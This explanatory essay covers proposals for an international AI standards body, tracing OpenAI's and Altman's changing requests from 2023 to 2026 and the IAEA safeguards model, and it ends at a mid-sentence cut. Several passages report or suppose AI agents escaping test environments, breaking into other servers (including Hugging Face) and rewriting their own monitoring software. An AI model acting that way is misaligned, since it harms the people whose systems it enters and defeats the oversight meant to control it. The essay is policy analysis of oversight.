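# An International Standards Body for AI: The Proposals, Their Nuclear and Aviation Models, and China's Place in Them

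## What would an international AI standards body do, and who does that work now?

An international AI standards body is a proposed organisation through which countries would agree on common rules for how developers test AI systems before release, what they disclose about them and how they keep them secure. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and many others have called for one since 2023. They are mainly concerned with frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time and are built by a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese. They usually cite one of two older organisations as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal writes the rules that let an aircraft from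 one country fly safely into another.

As of early December 2026, no international body has that kind of power over frontier developers, although many organisations do parts of the work. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" can have at least four different jobs in mind.

### Four jobs, one rule

An international AI standards body could, for example, require developers to report any serious AI incident to a named office within a set period, such as 72 hours, of discovering it. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter asking for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news-agency story drawn from Reuters.

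A standards body would write the rule. Its committees would have to decide what counts as serious (any case where a model deletes a customer's files, for example, or only cases where it breaks into another company's servers). They would also have to decide whether the reporting deadline runs from when an engineer first notices something odd or from when the company confirms it, and what the report must contain. The result would be a standard, which is an agreed technical specification or procedure that is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The committee that wrote it has no power to act against a company that ignores it.

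A licensing authority issues the licenses that companies legally need to build or release a system. It would make prompt incident reporting a condition of the license, and a company that hid an incident could lose the right to offer its model. Licensing needs a law backed by penalties, so it nearly always belongs to national governments.

An inspectorate has the right to check on site whether people follow the rules. Its staff would compare a developer's internal logs with the reports it had filed and look for unreported incidents, because without inspections regulators would mostly learn about incidents from honest companies.

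Scientific assessment is slower. A panel of experts would read several years of incident reports and ask whether incidents are becoming more common, which safeguards failed, and whether 72 hours is short enough to matter. Governments might tighten the rule in response, but the panel could not order anyone to do anything.

One organisation could do all of this, or four could share the work. The work is already divided in nuclear power, where national regulators license power stations and the IAEA's inspectors track nuclear material.

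### Two surveys of the options

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts the possible work into eight functions. Four concern science and technology: doing safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper counts both audits and licensing as monitoring, but the difference matters for the incident rule, because an inspector who finds a hidden incident does not automatically have the power to stop the model.

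Ho and colleagues then grouped the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would report on the state of knowledge, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. They thought this worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that consensus would be easy to reach. The IPCC's recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI.

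An Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to what people usually mean by a standards body. It would set safety standards, help countries put them into practice, and possibly monitor compliance. Under the least intrusive form of monitoring, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Under a stricter form, the organisation would review national regulators, as ICAO does for aviation and the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. Under the most intrusive form, inspectors would visit large data centres. Countries are less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring. The organisation would also have to write rules quickly enough to keep up with the technology, give states a reason to join, and decide which systems to cover when a model that was at the frontier a year ago is already outdated and widely available.

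The remaining two models have less to do with rules. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that lack them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does with vaccines. But a system capable enough to be worth sharing may also be capable enough to cause harm if misused. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, would gather researchers, computing power and access to models in one place for safety research. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models they need to understand, and those companies might refuse to share the models. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a "CERN for AI".

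In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by function into seven types. The right-hand column below matches those types to the four models.

| Type in Maas and Villalobos | Precedents that proposals often cite | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
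| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 | none |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, International Maritime Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA safeguards, arms-control treaties | the same organisation, if it monitors compliance |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | none |
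| International joint research | CERN, the International Space Station | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

There have been many proposals for enforcement bodies but few for emergency bodies. This is a problem for the incident rule, since somebody has to receive the report and warn other countries. Maas and Villalobos suggest a precedent that the AI literature had overlooked, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a state to alert others when radiation from an accident may cross its borders. Their survey also includes a proposal for a Global AI Observatory, in which scientific assessors would manage a standardised incident database. The two ideas are compatible, because the same report can be used first to warn other countries and later as data.

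They also caution that founding a new institution is only one of several approaches, and that governments have lately tended to extend old rules or adapt existing organisations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise predicted many overlapping institutions instead of a single one, and that prediction has held up so far.

### The bodies at work in late 2026

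The body that most literally writes AI standards is a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up jointly in 2017. Its members are national standards organisations, one per country, rather than governments as such. The American member runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) names officers for its working groups from Canada, Ireland, Japan, China and the United States. The parent committee's list for its May 2026 meeting, in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), has 25 participating members, including China, Russia and the United States.

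SC 42 has published 45 standards, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. They cover vocabulary, risk management, data quality, the testing of neural networks and, in ISO/IEC 42001, the management system a company should have for its AI work. All are voluntary. A company can hire a private auditor to certify that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, but the auditor examines the company's procedures and does not certify any particular model.

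The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that nearly every state belongs to. Its technical standards, known as Recommendations, become binding only when a country writes them into its law. Its work on AI has mostly been to bring people together. The AI governance dialogue it organised with 53 UN entities in July 2025 drew participants from around 170 countries. The dialogue closed with a summary by the two chairs, the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (ITU, 2025).

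The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted AI Principles in 2019 that are not legally binding. It also runs an observatory of national AI policies and a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. France and Canada first planned the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 as an AI counterpart to the IPCC. It began in 2020 as a looser expert partnership and merged into the OECD's AI work in 2024, with 44 member countries at the time.

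In 2023 the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union taking part) started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI. One action is to work towards sharing information about incidents, but it has no deadline and no named office to receive the reports. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code.

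Governments founded a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counts it among the most tangible results of the series of AI summits. The American member also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The institutes have tested models jointly to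 learn whether teams in different countries get comparable results. The network cannot compel its members or any company to act.

China takes part in ISO, IEC and the ITU but not in the OECD, the G7 or the institutes' network. It has led the founding of a separate body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

The two newest bodies are ones the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. Both deal only with civilian AI.

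The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution asks for one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the IPCC's. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in 2025 but divided over the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the 40 names, from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two. The United States cast one of the votes against.

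The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that governments need solid evidence to write good rules but may act too late for the rules to help if they wait for it. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel also found more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, which are fragmented and rarely tested to see whether they work. This suggests that writing more of them would not be enough.

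The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and every UN member may attend on equal terms. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the first session, in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). This is awkward for anyone who wants a safety standards body, because its members would be governments.

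The session's formal product was an 18-page summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. De Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that universal membership gives the forum legitimacy but makes agreement beyond the lowest common denominator hard. The second session takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder task of leading governments to "common understandings" on priorities before a review in September 2027, as the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue on their present terms.

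### Who could check a developer?

Suppose a model being tested at a company in one country escapes its test environment and breaks into servers in another. The scientists' open letter of October 2026 followed several cases of roughly this kind. SC 42 could define such an event as reportable. The OECD's monitor would pick it up once journalists reported it, the safety institute in the company's home country might investigate if its government wished, and the UN panel could cite the case in its next annual report. But none of them could require the company to report within 72 hours, send someone to read its logs, or order it to switch the model off.

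Ho and colleagues' 2023 table of existing efforts listed ISO/IEC under standards and the OECD, its AI partnership, the G7 and the ITU under consensus-building, but left the space for monitoring compliance blank. Bodies that governments have founded since then have added scientific assessment, joint testing and a forum open to all states. There is still no international body that monitors compliance, because such a body has only the authority that states give it, and no group of states has yet given one the right to enter a private AI laboratory.

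The European Union comes closest to doing this work now. Its AI Act is binding law in 27 countries and lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine the companies behind them, including foreign companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The signatories of the letter evidently disagree. The EU's leverage comes from access to the European market, so it is weakest over a model that a foreign company has not released there, such as one involved in an incident during testing.

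## What have Sam Altman and others asked for since 2023?

The heads of the leading AI companies have several times asked governments for a body that could inspect AI developers and hold them to common rules. Their requests have changed considerably since 2023, mostly over who could refuse a company permission to build AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman wanted an agency that could take that permission away. By September 2026 OpenAI was proposing international standards under which nobody could do so unless a national government created that power.

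### Licenses and inspectors

OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules he would write, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license from a company that broke safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit the models. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) added that regulation should encourage safety while leaving people able to use the technology.

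Altman mainly asked the senators for American legislation. He said the United States should act first but that the rules would eventually have to be global. He named the IAEA as a precedent and admitted that the idea sounded naive.

The international proposal came six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. Any project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing work used to train or run a model), would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set the level of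 security they had to maintain. They hoped that tracking compute and electricity would make this workable, presumably because a very large training run would be hard to hide. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could adopt them before the agency existed.

They also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The limit attracted less attention than the IAEA comparison, but it came up again in 2026.

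The founders said the agency should deal with existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. The founders gave no number for the threshold, but they evidently put the models of 2023 below it, because they compared the risks of those models with the risks of other internet technologies. The proposal therefore placed no requirements on any product that OpenAI was then selling.

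Altman repeated the comparison in Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023, during a tour of world capitals. He described the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guardrails around a very dangerous technology, and he hoped the United Arab Emirates would help do the same for AI. He said current systems were not that dangerous but could become dangerous quickly. A few days later he told a Beijing conference by video link that China should play a key role in shaping the guardrails, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the same month that he was open to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

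Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, preferred to build institutions in stages. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that governments could start with a scientific panel like the IPCC, then add a CERN for safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA to audit systems. In early 2025 he described much the same set of institutions for artificial general intelligence, with a "technical UN" above them to decide how people should use the technology.

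### The retreat from licensing

Altman still wanted an international agency in May 2024. On the *All-In* podcast he said it should make sure developers of the most powerful systems had tested them properly, as regulators do with new aircraft. He preferred an agency to a detailed law because he expected any law written then to be wrong within a year.

By July he was writing mainly about rivalry with China and Russia. He called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to ensure that a democratic vision of AI won out over an authoritarian one, as Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reported. Fortune (2024) summarised the warning in his *Washington Post* op-ed that week that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data and develop new cyberweapons. The op-ed presented the IAEA as only one possible model. Altman also suggested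 linking up the new AI safety institutes or copying ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names. Neither the institutes nor ICANN can order a developer to do anything. He still wrote that the effort would require a continuing dialogue with China.

OpenAI stopped asking for licensing in the United States over the same period. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies.

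On 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked for licenses, Altman testified before a Senate committee again. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt heavy-handed, European-style prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework.

Cruz asked a leading question, and Altman's two answers could be reconciled, since the 2023 plan covered only the most powerful systems. But Altman did not defend licenses for those systems then, and OpenAI's main proposals for American law since have not included licenses. I would call this a real retreat in domestic policy. The company never quite gave up the international idea. In November 2025 it said the whole field might have to slow down as systems came closer to improving themselves.

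### The global body returns

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revived the IAEA comparison in May 2026, when reporters asked about an American summit with China. He said the United States could use its lead to start building a global body that might include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a stronger proposal on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), they wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This goes further than setting conditions on the release of a finished model, because it would apply to research inside the company. They did not explain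 who would decide when to slow down, or how anyone would check.

Five days earlier OpenAI had published its plan for the United States, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The plan would make CAISI, the American government's testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models but could only recommend fixes. *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* quotes the plan's statement that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". Eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an accompanying essay. Under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic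 Governance of Frontier AI*. In June 2026 both companies wanted mandatory federal testing, but they disagreed over whether the government should be able to block a model that failed.

Altman's next proposal, in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, was for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and enforce its rules by making AI available to the countries and companies that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that he cited aviation safety, international financial standards and the IAEA as models, and that he had raised the idea around a G7 summit in France. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para "tornar a IA segura para todos"* (2026) explains that countries that joined would get stable access to the most advanced models in return. The offer was timely because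 in June an order from the US Commerce Department had led Anthropic to pull two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market, and foreign customers had seen how quickly access could end.

The bargain would most affect countries that depend on American models. China builds its own, so the threat of losing access would do little to make it join or comply. Wright (2026), in *America First*, suspects that the phrase "US-led" was partly meant to make global cooperation palatable to Donald Trump. Altman insisted that elected representatives, not the labs, should write the rules.

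### Standards without licenses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal test. By September the company was asking for more than it had in June. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and for international agreement on when development should "slow or stop". Amodei then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman replied that pacing did not mean stopping, and that laboratories could start without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He thought they would most clearly need governments for international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

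OpenAI published its detailed international plan on 21 September. It asked the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for frontier models, and particularly for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The existing network of AI safety institutes would be the starting point, with CAISI and national industry bodies running the American part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists what the standards could cover:

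- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a company runs without people
- which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law.

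Suppose a company's automated research system starts to rewrite the software that monitors it. A standard of this kind might require a person to review the change at once. Whether an official checked that the review took place would depend on the country. Under the 2023 plan, an international inspector could have checked and restricted the company's deployments.

The weaker plan's clear advantage is that countries can adopt it without a treaty. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and shared technical standards may be about as much as his administration would tolerate. The drawback is that the standards have no effect in a country that ignores them.

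Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council the next day. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman asked for common ways to test capabilities, assess risks and keep humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, and that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, a ban on any catastrophic risk is stricter than anything in OpenAI's written proposals, since nobody can show that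 a risk is zero.

Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were bigger than any one company. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their calls to "pace the frontier". Pacing allows for releases, so this does not prove bad faith, but it does show that the term commits companies to very little.

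### Altman's three paths

In private, Altman still seems to prefer the 2023 design. He spoke to OpenAI staff in the week of 13 October 2026 about how the race to superintelligence might end. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on 19 October, citing people familiar with the talk, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. Other outlets' accounts derive from The Information's report.

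Altman appeared to favour an international body like the IAEA. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the use of compute worldwide, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). It would depend on the cooperation of the countries that build frontier models, including China.

He called another path the "Demis plan", after Hassabis. The main laboratories would merge into one organisation like CERN, or work within it, and the organisation would supply models to member countries. This would remove the competition that pushes companies to release models too early, but rivals would have to give up their separate businesses.

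Altman called the remaining path the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. One developer would reach self-improving AI first, become overwhelmingly rich, and deprive its rivals of computing power, or in Altman's words "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). He called this terrible and said he included it for completeness. The label probably refers to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky gave burning all the world's GPUs as an example of the drastic step that the first builder of safe superintelligence might have to take. Yudkowsky has since campaigned for an international ban on building superintelligence.

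OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to support. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that there were too few workable proposals for limiting the speed of development. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals.

### Thresholds that nobody yet enforces

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which society could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed requiring a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability threshold.

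They would measure capability chiefly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raises *e* to that average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece i. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options each time.

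Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers can track it throughout training, but it has serious problems as the basis for an international rule. Scores depend on the test text and on how each company's software splits text into pieces. Pachocki concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a perplexity threshold while its models became much more capable by other means. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, but outsiders cannot check them because it computed them with internal code.

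At the first threshold, the developer would have to show that it can still reliably monitor what its models do. OpenAI chose this test because it has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI's post does not specify who would judge whether a developer had passed. If a government could reject the developer's evidence, the scheme would amount to a license, close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. If each company judged itself, the scheme would differ little from existing voluntary safety policies. Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours before the post appeared.

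### A regulator that the companies would run

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a different kind of body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been working on such a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on The Information's reporting.

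The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it looks because FINRA's power comes from federal law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts the firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The three AI companies initially wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order that would have provided it did not win enough support inside the administration. An AI company that left their authority, or never joined, could still release models, and the founders have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke the rules.

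Reports differ on how far the plan has progressed. Some describe the companies as already creating the authority, which makes it sound as if it exists. The companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but in October they still disagreed on key points. It appears not to have launched by early December 2026.

The scientists' October open letter asked for an international body instead of a private one. Its proposed containment standards would apply while a company is still testing a model, which is when several of the year's incidents happened.

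The table sets these requests side by side.

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who inspects | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to the Senate, May 2023 | US developers above a level of capability | A federal agency and independent auditors | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing a license |
| OpenAI's founders, 22 May 2023 | Any project in the world above a threshold | An international authority | The authority, by restricting deployment |
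| Altman to the Senate, May 2025 | Developers under one light-touch federal framework | Not specified | Nobody before release |
| OpenAI's US blueprint, June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI | Nobody; CAISI recommends fixes |
| Anthropic's US framework, June 2026 | Frontier developers | A federal testing regime | The government, before or after release |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Countries and companies that join | The forum, in outline | The forum in effect, by withholding access |
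| OpenAI's international standards, September 2026 | Nobody, until a country adopts them | Each country decides | Each country decides |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Companies that join | Auditors it certifies | Not settled |
| Altman's IAEA path, October 2026 | Developers of the most powerful systems | An international body, before release | Probably that body |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Every frontier developer | Not specified | Not specified |

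### Do companies ask for global rules to avoid domestic ones?

Critics often suspect that companies like the idea of an international agency because it is years away. In their view, asking for one requires nothing of a company, makes it look responsible, and gives it a reason to oppose a law that a legislature could pass this year.

OpenAI's record gives the suspicion some support. In June 2023, while Altman was travelling the world to ask for an IAEA for AI, *Time* reported from official documents that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Altman had said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. The company's opposition to SB 1047 and its 2025 request for relief from state laws fit the same pattern. Its June 2026 blueprint again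 asked Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, days before Altman and Pachocki called for a global organisation. OpenAI filed to go public around the same time, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, so it also had reason to reassure investors.

Lehane's September post is OpenAI's best reply to the charge that it only wants delay. He endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature and needed only a signature to become law, which a company seeking only delay would be unlikely to do. One sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another regulates AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, and said OpenAI would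 support state laws until Congress acted. He listed laws the company already supported in California, New York and Illinois.

OpenAI also argues that the first company to take precautions puts itself at a disadvantage. In September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, without knowing whether its competitors were taking similar care, and it says this hurt its competitive position. I find this convincing as a reason for common rules, but much less so as a reason for global ones. Google, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, and a federal law would bind them all. An international agreement is needed only to bind foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones.

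Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia say that rules like the Standards Authority's would mainly protect the current leaders from competition. This is in some tension with the suspicion that the rules are too distant to matter, though rules that are easy for the companies that wrote them could still be hard for a newcomer to meet. OpenAI replies that frontier requirements should cover only a handful of rich laboratories and exempt startups, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents. Zuckerberg and Huang have interests of their own, since Meta would have to follow the rules and Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry.

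A report about OpenAI's early years has made some people more skeptical of its calls for cooperation. Brockman once suggested raising money by playing rival governments, including China's and Russia's, against each other, perhaps in a bidding war, according to a *New Yorker* account retold in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Former employees say that executives liked the idea and dropped it after staff talked of resigning. OpenAI calls that description ridiculous and says people only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Even if the former employees are right, the episode is evidence about motives years ago and has little bearing on whether an international body, which the scientists who wrote in October also want, is a good idea.

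I think the suspicion was largely fair for 2024 and 2025 but has been less fair since September 2026, when OpenAI began to back binding domestic laws. The remaining suspicion is about the power to stop a release. Altman asked in 2023 for a domestic regulator with that power, and OpenAI has not publicly backed one since, though it has accepted audits, incident reports and compulsory testing. Anthropic included the power in its own framework in June, which shows that a frontier company can support it.

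## How does the nuclear agency police its rules, and could an AI agency do the same?

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance mainly through bookkeeping. A country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. The agency cannot license a reactor, close one or fine anybody. An AI agency with the same powers could not block a model, a power Altman wanted a regulator to have in 2023. It could do some of the same bookkeeping for the chips that train large models, but it would have little control over a finished model that people have already copied.

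### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American plan for nuclear control went much further than the IAEA does. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No country could veto its punishments. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and warns that an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead will look just as unfair to that country's rivals.

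In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, by which time the Soviet Union also had the bomb, President Eisenhower proposed something more modest, an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The IAEA's founding Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), took effect in July 1957. Under it, the agency should spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure "so far as it is able" that nobody uses its help for military purposes. At first the agency could apply safeguards, its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, only to things it had supplied or to activities that states asked it to cover, so a country that wanted neither help nor inspection could ignore it.

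The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, made inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. They promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five members that had already tested weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Those five (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) did not have to accept inspection. They have since volunteered some sites, but the agency checks only "selected facilities" among them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and inspectors see only particular items in those countries.

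One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both preferred that no other country get nuclear weapons. By that account, the offer of help in exchange for inspections explains why small countries signed, but the superpowers had to want the treaty first.

### How safeguards work

A country under full safeguards first declares its nuclear sites. For each site, it describes the layout, the material the site will hold and how that material moves through it. It has to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a new one. The agency uses the description to choose where to measure and where to put cameras and seals.

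The site then keeps accounts, and inspectors check them against physical measurements. For any period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

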